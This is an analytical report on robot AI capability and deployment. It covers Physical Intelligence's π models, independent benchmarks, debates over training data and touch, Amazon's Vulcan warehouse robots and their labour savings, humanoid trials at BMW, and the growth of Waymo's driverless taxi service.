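Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes software for other companies' robots, has published the longest series of results. In April 2025 it tested its π0.5 model on a wheeled robot with two arms, which cleaned kitchens and bedrooms it had not seen in training. The robot scored 83% with familiar kinds of object. That score is an average that gives credit for partly finished chores, such as putting some of the dishes in the sink, so it is a more lenient measure than Figure's.

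In the most informative part of the test, the company left out some of the training data. The robot had about 400 hours of data from machines of its own type, plus data the company had collected with stationary arms in many other homes. Without the stationary-arm data, the success rate fell from 83% to 57%, and the share of instructions the robot followed with unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 33%. Data from many homes evidently helped a great deal, even when a different robot had collected it.

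Physical Intelligence's next test is useful because an outsider chose the tasks, whereas companies can choose ones that suit their robots. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores that he expected to be beyond current methods. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 to do them, training it further on examples of each task, with under nine hours of examples for most tasks. Its robots opened and went through a self-closing door, turned a key in a lock, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. Across the tasks, they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through on average. The company didn't give the number of attempts, and said that the policies were often inconsistent. A model that had learned from images and text but had no robot pretraining never succeeded,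 and got 9% of the way through on average. This fills a gap in Figure's comparison by showing that, at least for these tasks, knowledge from the internet was a poor substitute for robot pretraining.

Two of the five hardest tasks were physically impossible for the robot, even with better software. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a tool.

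By April 2026 the company had a model that could do some of these tasks without further training. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues trained a single model on data from many kinds of robot, videos of people, and attempts by earlier models, including failed ones. Mixing good and bad examples would normally teach a robot to do something in between, so the researchers labelled each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is at work, its instructions specify a fast, high-quality attempt. A second model can also draw a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which the robot uses as a target.

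The single model roughly matched versions that the company had trained specially for tasks such as making espresso, turning a shirt inside out and building a box. For laundry and boxes, it completed more successful attempts per hour than the specialized versions. A model that can do many tasks as soon as it is installed may matter more to the prospect of robots doing most physical work than a higher success rate, because developers cannot spend days training a robot for each of the thousands of tasks in physical jobs.

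π0.7 also carried skills between machines. It folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots, mostly small, light ones. It even changed its grip to suit the larger arms, taking hold of the cloth from straight above where people operating the small robots had tilted the gripper. For comparison, ten experienced operators tried to fold a shirt by remote control on the large arms for the first time. They averaged 90.9% of the way through the task, and with the help of the generated pictures the model did about as well. Google DeepMind had reported the same kind of transfer in September 2025 with Gemini Robotics 1.5, which performed tasks on a humanoid after learning them only on a pair of table-mounted arms.

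π0.7 still needed a person to teach it truly new tasks. For example, a person had to talk it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer: grasp the handle, open the fryer, pick up the potato. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train a second model to give the same prompts, and the robot could then do the task without a person's help. Teaching this way takes much less work than guiding the robot's arms. Earlier models mostly failed to follow the instructions.

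Physical Intelligence now rents out its models. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), published in October, describes a service that lets other companies fine-tune them on their own data. One team got a robot to smooth the edges of small metal parts after four days of work. Such examples show how quickly people can adapt the models, but not how often the adapted models work.

### Tests that developers don't run

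Developers' own figures are hard to compare because each company sets its own tasks and standard of success. Several groups have tried to give many models the same test.

In RoboArena, which began in 2025, evaluators at seven universities test policies on the same type of robot arm. An evaluator picks any task, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and records which one did better. These comparisons produce a fair ranking over a wide range of tasks, much as chess games produce ratings. But the ranking can't show whether the best policy is good enough to use, because a policy can rise in it while failing most of the time.

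RoboChallenge, which opened in October 2025, measures how often robots succeed at a fixed set of 30 tabletop tasks. Developers train their entries on examples supplied by the organisers, who then run each entry on their own real robots, ten times per task. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, succeeded in 28% of the 300 attempts and π0.5 in 43%. In January 2026 Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, took the lead with 50%.

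The newest scores come from simulation, which costs less than testing real robots. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, puts a model from Manifold AI at the top of the RoboDojo simulation ranking, ahead of Nvidia, OpenAI and Physical Intelligence, with an average success rate of 36%. The best-known model, π0.5, scored even lower on another simulated test, MolmoSpaces. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, a news page, lists it at 20.5%, against 30.8% for a smaller model that Multiverse Computing derived from it. Both figures come from Multiverse, which had an interest in the comparison.

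The same model can therefore have three very different scores:

| Test of π0.5 | Who reported it | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning in unfamiliar homes, familiar kinds of object | Physical Intelligence | Real robot | 83% |
| 30 tabletop tasks | RoboChallenge | Real robots | 43% |
| MolmoSpaces | Multiverse Computing | Simulation | 20.5% |

These results don't show that Physical Intelligence exaggerated, because its score gives credit for parts of a chore, while RoboChallenge counts only finished tasks. A model trained on real camera images may also do badly in a simulator because the simulated images look different from real ones. Still, on tasks that its developer didn't select, a robot's results will probably be closer to the middle row than the top one.

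Robots are much less reliable over a range of tasks than they can be at a single task that their developers have worked on for months. Sunday's 99.1% was for folding a garment, while Figure's 56%, the 52% in the Robot Olympics and the 50% on RoboChallenge each covered a range of tasks. Those three scores don't show that robots can do about half of household tasks, because people who design tests avoid tasks that every robot can do and tasks that none can, so scores tend to land in the middle whatever the state of the art.

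There isn't enough repeated measurement to estimate a rate of progress. RoboChallenge comes closest, where three models released over about fifteen months scored 28%, 43% and 50%. But with 300 attempts each, the gap between the last two is barely larger than chance could produce. Developers can also tune their models to a fixed list of 30 tasks, which makes later scores rise faster than general ability. RoboDojo and MolmoSpaces are too new to show a trend, and their scores can't be combined with RoboChallenge's. Physical Intelligence compares each model with its previous ones on the same tasks, and π0.7 clearly beat π0.5 and π0.6 at following instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. Those comparisons show that the models are improving, but they don't give a rate, because the company picks new tasks for each paper.

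Success rates also leave out speed and cost. In a 2026 review, the research group Epoch AI looked for the best robot, whatever its shape, at each of a set of industrial, household and navigation tasks. It judged the robots on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and how well they worked in new places and with new objects, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. However, the review could only cover tasks with enough demonstrations or deployments to judge, so its findings depend partly on what companies have chosen to show.

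### Is there enough data to learn from?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that robots can improve the way language models have. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, he described a "100,000-year data gap": a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable body of data exists for robots. If he is right, results like Figure's will level off long before robots are reliable, because their developers will run out of training examples.

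Companies have responded by paying people to film themselves. ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) describes Figure's Index, the collection of human behaviour behind Helix 2.5. When Figure announced Index in August 2026, more than 44,000 people a week were contributing videos of everyday activity, and Figure had paid contributors $15 million. By early September they were uploading 35 minutes of video every second. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Index had more than 90,000 weekly contributors by October.

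Index gains 35 minutes of video a second, or about 2,100 years of video a year. At that rate, it would take almost half a century to reach 100,000 years. Figure plans to collect a hundred times as much, which would cut the time to about six months. Much of the raw video is repetitive or useless, and Figure discards some of it, but the amount of data no longer looks like a permanent obstacle.

It is less clear whether this is the right kind of data. A video shows where a person's hand went, but not how hard it pressed or which movements of a robot's joints would have the same effect. Goldberg has made this objection to learning from online video. Figure's trial is the best evidence against it so far, because the robot learned something useful from Index that it could not learn from the examples of the chores alone. Physical Intelligence also reported in December 2025 that robots can learn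 from human video, but only once the model has been trained on varied robot data. In one test, the robot data showed eggs being put into cartons, and only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. The robot could already pick up an egg, and it learned from the videos where to put each one. These results suggest that video can extend a robot's existing skills more easily than it can replace practice.

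The other source of data is robots at work. Goldberg favours using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work. π0.7 offers some support for this approach. When Ai and colleagues left earlier models' attempts out of its training, it did worse on all four tasks they checked, especially in speed. Generalist AI, a start-up whose GEN models were early evidence that more data improves robots predictably, had gathered 270,000 hours of real manipulation by November 2025, or about 31 years. That is a large amount for robotics but a tiny fraction of Goldberg's 100,000 years. Data from working robots will grow with the number of robots, but nobody will employ a robot until it is fairly reliable, and the data is meant to make it reliable.

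### Can robots be dexterous without touch?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that developers are collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive kinds. Brooks cites an experiment in which a woman took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after researchers numbed her fingertips, though she could still see. In his view, speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers had already spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures. He argues that engineers have no comparable experience with touch, and that a robot trained only on video lacks the touch information that makes hands skilful.

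One answer is to give robots a sense of touch. Figure says that fingertip sensors and palm cameras let Helix 02 take single pills out of a container and push exact amounts from a syringe, which its earlier robots could not do. If so, this supports the part of Brooks's argument that says touch helps. But a few sensors in each fingertip are far fewer than the 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand, and the 90,000 people filming their chores for Index are not recording what their fingers feel.

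Robots have also managed surprisingly well without a sense of force or many-fingered hands. Holson picked some of his Olympic tasks, such as spreading peanut butter, turning a sock inside out and using a key, because he thought they required one or the other. Robots did them with cameras and simple pincers. After seeing the results, Holson wrote, as quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain in challenge*, "I was wrong on all those counts". Black and colleagues' match-striking arms also had pincers instead of hands.

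A camera can often substitute for touch, because a person or a robot can see a knife bend or a slice of bread start to slide. This works less well when the hand hides the object, or when something breaks before it visibly moves. The trials show that such tasks are possible without touch, but not that a robot can do them as dependably as a person. The average success rate was 52%, so touch could still improve results substantially. No published trial has compared the same robot on the same set of hard tasks with its touch sensors on and off, at a large enough scale to establish how much they help.

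## Robots already at work in factories, warehouses and homes

A working robot has to run for months, handle whatever arrives and cost less than the alternative. Few trials test any of this, so records of robots at work are the best evidence about reliability and adoption, though companies choose which records to publish.

### Fourteen tasks, five grades

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Epoch AI's review of robots, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded 14 tasks on a five-level scale, based on the best robot they could find for each.

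| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility; manoeuvring underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities shown in controlled places, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
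| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills shown under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Eleven of the tasks mainly involve handling objects, and robots do only one of those in production. The other three mainly involve getting from place to place, and robots have at least reached the pilot stage in all of them. The review doesn't weight tasks by how many people do them, so the counts can't be turned into a share of physical work.

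The grades apply to whole tasks, which makes them a stricter test than most demonstrations. By February 2026 one company's robot had loaded a dishwasher and another's had wiped counters and washed a pan, but no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen. The reviewers gave little credit for skills that a robot had shown only on familiar objects. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lock, but it lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, so the reviewers suspected that the company had trained it on that lock. Benjie Holson, who set the task, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that such training usually takes hundreds of demonstrations by a person operating the robot remotely.

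Robots in the review were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot three times slower than a person does nearly seven hours' worth of human work, close to a full eight-hour shift, but one that is ten times slower does only two. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can leave the robot to fold laundry and go out.

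Some of the review is already out of date. The reviewers had seen no sign that Figure's robots could tidy an unfamiliar room, but Helix 2.5 has since done so in rented homes. They gave cooking the lowest grade partly because no robot had learned new recipes from a few examples, but π0.7 has since learned to load an air fryer from spoken coaching. Neither result is clearly enough to raise a task by a whole grade. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its chores, while the reviewers thought a large consumer market would need robots to complete more than 90%.

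The grade for sorting packages may have been too low from the start. Amazon's Robin arms already pick packages from a pile and place them on mobile robots, although the reviewers' harder version of the task also included rotating and spreading the packages.

### Amazon's million robots

Amazon reports that it has deployed a million robots across more than 300 facilities. Most of them carry things. The company's established Hercules robot follows a structured grid, lifts a set of shelves and brings it to a worker, according to BTW Media. The worker doesn't have to walk to the shelves but still picks up the goods. Some of Amazon's more dexterous models have worked in only one building or a handful of workcells.

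Companies sometimes stop using new robots soon after announcing them, so a count of announcements can include robots no longer in use. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced Amazon's Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robot arms. In a note added to the announcement four months later, Amazon said it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but was keeping the underlying technology.

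Working robots provide far larger samples than trials. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) compared two versions of Robin's picking software over a million picks each. If 1% of picks fail, a sample of that size gives the failure rate to within about 0.02 percentage points. With the 300 attempts in a RoboChallenge test, the margin can be more than five points. Amazon can therefore detect improvements too small to measure in a laboratory test, and accumulate them over time.

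### Vulcan, item by item

Amazon's Vulcan robots have force sensors and work on fabric shelves crammed with unrelated products. There are two kinds, one that puts goods into storage (stowing) and one that takes them out (picking). Leonida (2025) reported in *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* that the company had gone from a pilot with six robots to a test with 30 at its warehouse in Spokane, Washington. Amazon has since taken Vulcan to Hamburg and plans to install it at more sites, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*.

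*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), written by Amazon's own engineers, is the most detailed record of this work. It describes the stowing robot and the results of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. First, a person takes items out of a plastic tote, checks them for damage, holds back unsuitable ones such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. The conveyor fills a wall of 32 slots beside each robot. When a set of shelves arrives, cameras look for space behind the elastic bands that hold the goods in. A program then chooses an item and a compartment it should fit. A hook pulls the bands aside, a metal plank pushes the existing goods over if necessary, and a gripper with a small conveyor belt on each side feeds the new item in.

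The stowing robot's equipment does not resemble a human hand. People are still faster at rearranging the goods inside a compartment, but the robot makes up some of the time by doing several steps at once, such as opening the bands while the gripper collects the next item. In March 2025, the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor.

That is a large improvement on the robots of a decade ago. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reported that the winning robot in an Amazon competition picked about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person. The tasks were different, so only the ratios are comparable. The robots worked at about a quarter of human speed in 2016 and 92% in 2025.

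Vulcan averaged 224 items an hour over a month of ordinary operation, compared with 243 for people. Hudson and colleagues found that new planning software made the robot about 7% faster, which would raise its average to 240, still just below the human average. Their paper therefore doesn't quite support the claim in *Enter*, a trade-press article from Inbound Logistics, that Vulcan is now slightly faster than the average person. In the software test, a single workcell reached 308 items an hour with the old software and 326 with the new, so even a test inside the same warehouse can overstate normal output.

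| Result of the attempt | Share of 100,000 attempts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | Nothing |
| Item not stowed, but still in the gripper | 9.3% | The robot tries again later |
| Something fell on the floor | 3.8% | A person deals with it |
| Something was damaged | 0.2% | A person deals with it |
| Other problem, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | Somebody should correct it |

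The failures in the second row only waste time. The drops are more serious and often have small causes. Sometimes the hook fails to clear a band, which then catapults the item back out. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the compartment, bent and slid off, and the robot didn't detect this because soft items give little resistance. Books are prone to damage because their pages catch on neighbouring items.

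These results don't fit easily with the Epoch AI review, which cites Vulcan as evidence that robots can pick and place varied items in production. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses was over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. But even excluding harmless failures, about 4% of the stowing robot's attempts in 2025 ended in a drop or damage. The robot may have improved by the time of the review, or the roboticists may have had simpler jobs in mind.

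### How much labour Vulcan saves

A robot's speed alone doesn't show how much human work it replaces, because people feed it and clean up after it. For each hour the robot runs, the labour saved is:

hours saved = *R*/*H* − *f* − *nt*

*R* is the robot's output per hour and *H* is a person's, so *R*/*H* is the time a person would need to do what the robot does in an hour. *f* is the human time spent feeding the robot, *n* is the number of times somebody has to step in, and *t* is how long each intervention takes.

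Hudson and colleagues provide most of the figures needed for this calculation. A person would need 55 minutes to stow 224 items. One person feeds three robots, so each robot uses 20 minutes of that person's time per hour. To stow 224 items in an hour with a success rate of 85.9%, the robot has to make about 261 attempts. At the rates in the table, about ten of these end with something dropped or damaged, or one every six minutes. The time needed to deal with each of these incidents, *t*, is unknown.

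| Time to deal with each dropped or damaged item | Human time per robot-hour | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 25 minutes | 54% |
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 45% |
| 2 minutes | 41 minutes | 26% |
| 3 minutes | 51 minutes | 7% |

If each mishap took someone about three and a half minutes to deal with, the robot would save no labour, even though it works at 92% of human speed. These rough estimates leave out repairs and jams, which would reduce the saving, and the items that people drop when they stow by hand, which would increase it. The engineers want to concentrate on defects now that the robot is nearly fast enough, because dealing with mishaps can use up the time it saves. Halving the number of dropped items would save as much human time as halving the time it takes to pick each one up.

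People also handle the items that Vulcan can't. Amazon says the robot can pick and stow about 75% of items, according to Digital Commerce 360, and the company uses software to identify the rest. The picking version can't handle items heavier than five pounds or longer than 14 inches.

Amazon may get much of the benefit of robots without replacing anyone who works at the shelves. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, the people working on the lower rows would be 4.5% faster and wouldn't need stepladders.

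Amazon's eventual target is for robots to stow 80% of items, at 300 an hour for more than 20 hours a day. Its workers stow over 14 billion items a year by hand, which at 243 an hour is roughly 29,000 full-time jobs. About 5,100 robots that met the target could handle 80% of those items. A company of Amazon's size could surely buy that many, so the supply of robots limits automation of this task less than their rate of one drop every six minutes.

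### Heavy boxes and identical towels

Stretch, a mobile arm from the American company Boston Dynamics, has the simpler job of moving heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor. Rivière and Denain judged that it looked faster than a person. It is on general sale, and companies including the clothing company Gap use it in their warehouses. An employee has to bring it to each container, but it then unloads the boxes on its own.

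The reviewers estimate that a Stretch costs between $300,000 and $500,000. If a buyer pays $400,000 and the robot lasts five years, the purchase price comes to $20 an hour at 4,000 hours of work a year, or $40 at 2,000 hours, before power, repairs and the employee's time. Stretch could therefore be worth buying for a warehouse with two busy shifts but not for one with a few deliveries a day, even though the robot is equally capable in both.

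The American start-up Dyna Robotics has the best record of sustained work with soft objects. Rivière and Denain report that its robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months at a commercial laundry, for ten of the laundry's clients, and that 99% passed the quality check, which means about 2,000 failed. Dyna's robots did hundreds of times more folding than Figure's did in its 30-home trial, and they did it for paying customers.

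In an earlier test, a Dyna robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. It succeeded 99.4% of the time and worked at roughly 60% of human speed. But 850 napkins in 24 hours is about one every 100 seconds, so a person would take a full minute to fold one, which seems slow. Perhaps the fold was elaborate, or the 60% figure excluded the time between napkins. Total output over a long period is usually a better measure than a claimed speed because it includes the pauses.

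The reviewers put laundry folding in the laboratory grade despite Dyna's commercial work, because a household's clothes vary much more than a laundry's nearly identical towels. That grade is fair for a home robot, but for the claim about physical work, a narrow machine that folds towels all day counts just as much as a versatile one, provided that enough people are paid to fold towels. Narrow machines could do a great deal of physical work if developers could adapt them cheaply to one job after another.

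### Humanoids at BMW

The best-known factory trial of humanoids took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional robot welded them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports totals of more than 1,250 hours of operation, 90,000 parts and 30,000 cars. Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months, while BMW Group says the robot supported production for 10.

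The robots worked fewer hours than the dates suggest. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays. One person working full time would work that many hours in about seven and a half months. The robots "contributed to" 30,000 cars by loading about three parts for each, a small share of the work of building a car.

Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the robots had to place parts to within five millimetres, complete each cycle in 84 seconds, load at least 99% of parts correctly in a shift, and need no human intervention. These are good measures of productive work, but Figure did not publish the robots' results on them. If each cycle covered the three parts for one car, the totals imply that the robots averaged roughly one cycle every 150 seconds of running time. They may still have met the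 84-second target, because they may have spent much of that time waiting for the production line.

Readers can't infer the number of interventions from the totals. A robot that needed help once a week and one that needed it every ten minutes could both have loaded 90,000 parts. Figure did disclose that the forearm was the part that failed most often, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. Finding such faults is a sensible reason for a manufacturer to run a pilot, even one that loses money.

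BMW was satisfied enough to continue, and plans to use the newer Figure 03 for sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work so far a "first demonstration" of the robot in that role at the plant. BMW's decision to continue is better evidence that the robots are useful than a press release, but the company may also want early experience with a technology that isn't yet worth its cost.

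The Epoch AI review also mentions a factory job that requires more difficult handling. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims they are 99% reliable at human speed. That would be impressive if true, because the connectors are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. But at 99% reliability, a robot that made one connection a minute would still fail about once every 100 minutes, and the consequences would depend on whether it detected the failure.

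### Robots on order

In November 2026 the warehouse operator GXO and the American robot maker Apptronik announced a plan to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoid robots over four years. Robotics and Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that expanded trials of picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes will begin in 2027. The plan depends on the robots meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety, and the first deployment should follow in North America in late 2027.

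The two companies have worked together since 2024 and expect the first deployment in this plan about three years after they started. If everything goes well and each robot does the work of four people, 1,000 robots would do the work of 4,000 people, out of the 400 million or more that the claim requires. The plan is still worth watching because GXO would pay for the robots as a service and could presumably stop if they were not worth the money.

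An outright purchase is weaker evidence that a robot does useful work. Laboratories buy humanoids for research, and some companies buy them for display, so shipment totals include many robots that do no paid work.

There is less evidence of robots doing useful work in homes than in factories or warehouses. 1X sells its humanoid, Neo, for $20,000 or $500 a month. For chores the robot can't yet do, owners can schedule sessions in which a remote worker supervises it. Rivière and Denain looked at a film of Neo watering plants and found that the robot did not appear to be acting on its own. They calculate that a household spending $175 a week on a cleaner would recover the robot's $20,000 price in around two years, but only if it could do everything the cleaner does.

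Loki Robotics, a cleaning company, says its wheeled robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but acknowledges that many unusual situations required a person to control the robots remotely. Remote help may be a good way to train a robot while keeping a customer happy. But if a person has to control the robot for two hours of an eight-hour shift, it has taken over at most six hours of work, and less if it works more slowly than a person. Loki's robot took about ten times as long as a person would to take out the trash.

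## How far driverless taxi services have spread

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, began offering driverless rides to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Six years later, its cars make more than half a million trips a week in ordinary traffic.

Several companies also run taxis with an employee on board who can step in. The totals below leave those rides out where the companies' figures allow it. Waymo has the longest driverless record.

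### Waymo's growth since 2020

Progress was slow at first after the Phoenix launch. Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023, more than two years later. Growth then became very fast. McKay's *Waymo Secures $5.6 Billion to Expand Robotaxi Service Across U.S. Cities* reports over 100,000 trips a week around October 2024, ten times as many as a year earlier. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025 and just over 20 million since the service began, so about three-quarters of its rides to that point took place in 2025.

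| Date | US cities | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | | About 10,000 |
| October 2024 | 3 | Over 100,000 |
| Spring 2025 | | About 230,000 |
| December 2025 | 5 | About 450,000 |
| April 2026 | 11 | Over 500,000 |
| November 2026 | 14 | Over 500,000 |

The spring 2025 figure of a million rides a month comes from Waymo (2025), and the December figure is an estimate by the investment research firm Sacra. Alphabet's chief executive announced the 500,000 figure in April (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's figures for November, which include a fleet of roughly 4,000 vehicles. Waymo had about 1,500 in May 2025, so the fleet has been doubling about every 13 months.

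City counts differ slightly between sources, probably because some include Las Vegas, where Waymo was still admitting riders gradually. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gave a count of 15 cities at the end of October.

### Growth has slowed

Weekly rides doubled about every three and a half months in the year to October 2024, and about every six and a half months over the next 14 months. In November 2026 the published figure for weekly rides was still "more than 500,000", as it had been in April.

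That phrase could be consistent with some growth, and California data help show how much. Waymo has to report its rides to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April.

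Waymo has about 2,150 cars in California, based on the city-by-city fleet estimates in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). That works out to about 166 trips per car each week. If the 1,650 or so cars elsewhere were just as busy, the national total would be around 630,000 trips a week. It is probably lower, because services in new cities take time to find customers. Herger's guess of 4 million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week, is too high because it starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is more than all of California averaged over the summer.

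Waymo's weekly rides have therefore grown by between 11% and 40% since December 2025. Even at the top of that range, they would take almost two years to double. Waymo added roughly 250,000 weekly rides during 2025, but at most 180,000 in the first eleven months of 2026. In late 2025 it expected to provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which no longer looks achievable.

Mileage growth has also slowed, though less clearly. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 96 million miles by June 2025 (EVMagz), 127 million by September (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), 170.7 million by December (Chowdhry, *Waymo*, 2026), more than 220 million by March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by June (Waymo safety page).

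| Quarter | Driverless miles added | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | About 31 million | |
| October–December 2025 | About 44 million | 41% |
| January–March 2026 | About 49 million | 13% |
| April–June 2026 | About 51 million | 4% |

These totals cover only Waymo's larger markets, so they exclude most of the cities that opened in 2026. The March update added Atlanta, including miles Waymo drove there in 2025. Growth was therefore probably slower in the first quarter than the table shows, and faster in the second.

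One cause of the slowdown was temporary. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Hubbard calculates that California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, and then jumped 24% in September as freeway access returned. (Waymo suspended freeway rides again in November.)

A shortage of cars doesn't seem to be the cause. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's California mileage rose 18% while its rides fell 3%. Hubbard reports that the share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, so roughly 85% of the extra miles were empty. Some empty driving is unavoidable because taxis have to travel to their next customer. California's air regulator put the share for human ride-hailing drivers at about 39% in 2018. Waymo may have been moving cars into new areas, or positioning them badly while freeways were closed to them.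 But its fleet may also have outgrown demand, in which case adding cars would not restore the old growth rate.

### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo first has people drive around a city to build the detailed map its cars use. Specialist drivers then supervise the cars as they drive themselves, while engineers look for local problems such as unusual junctions or tram lines. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes plans for both steps in a German city. When the company judges the software ready, it removes the supervisors, and its own staff are usually the first passengers. It then admits members of the public a few at a time from a waiting list, and eventually anyone with the app can book.

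Permits can hold up any of these steps. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive without a person, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. The commission approved Waymo's service in San Diego and Sacramento in mid-August 2026 (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Public rides began in San Diego about two weeks later. Many other states have lighter rules.

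The process used to take years. In the Phoenix suburbs, Waymo invited members of the public to ride with a safety driver in April 2017 and opened driverless rides to everyone three and a half years later. Tampa took less than a year:

| Step in Tampa | Date |
|---|---|
| Waymo names Tampa as a future city | November 2025 |
| Waymo announces the removal of human supervisors | 8 July 2026 |
| First public riders | 1 September 2026 |
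| Anyone can book a ride | 14 October 2026 |

*Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026) covers the July announcement, which also included San Diego, Denver and Las Vegas. Eight weeks later, three of the four cities had public riders, according to *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026). Tens of thousands of people had signed up, and Waymo was letting them in gradually, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Six weeks after that, Waymo opened the service to everyone in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio (Waymo, 2026).

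Waymo opened as many cities between January and April 2026 as it had in all the years before. This is some of the best evidence that any robot can transfer what it has learned to new places, because Waymo could not have expanded that fast if its software had to learn each city from scratch. The transfer isn't strictly zero-shot, since every city still needs a map and months of supervised driving. Waymo has also fallen behind its plans. In February it was preparing for service in more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By November, nine or ten had opened, all in the United States.

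### Areas, roads and weather

A city on Waymo's list may have only a few dozen cars. Herger's table, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives these figures for September 2026:

| Metropolitan area | Vehicles | Service area in square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 |
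| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 |
| Miami | Over 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | Over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | Over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Dozens each | 50 to 60 each |

About two-thirds of the cars are in three areas. Houston has one car per square mile, while Los Angeles has more than seven. Counting cities therefore overstates how widely the service has spread, and counting vehicles is a better guide.

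The areas in the table add up to about 1,600 square miles. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 more across five cities, and the new areas include La Jolla in San Diego and the coast south of Los Angeles (Lambert, 2026). Another 24 square miles around Las Vegas (Waymo, 2026) bring the total to nearly 1,900, which is less than 2% of the country's urban land.

A driverless taxi company can have permission to operate in a far larger area than it serves. Hubbard notes that Waymo's California filing covered 6,298 census tracts in the third quarter, up from 1,796, because the state had approved a much larger territory. Waymo doesn't yet serve most of that territory.

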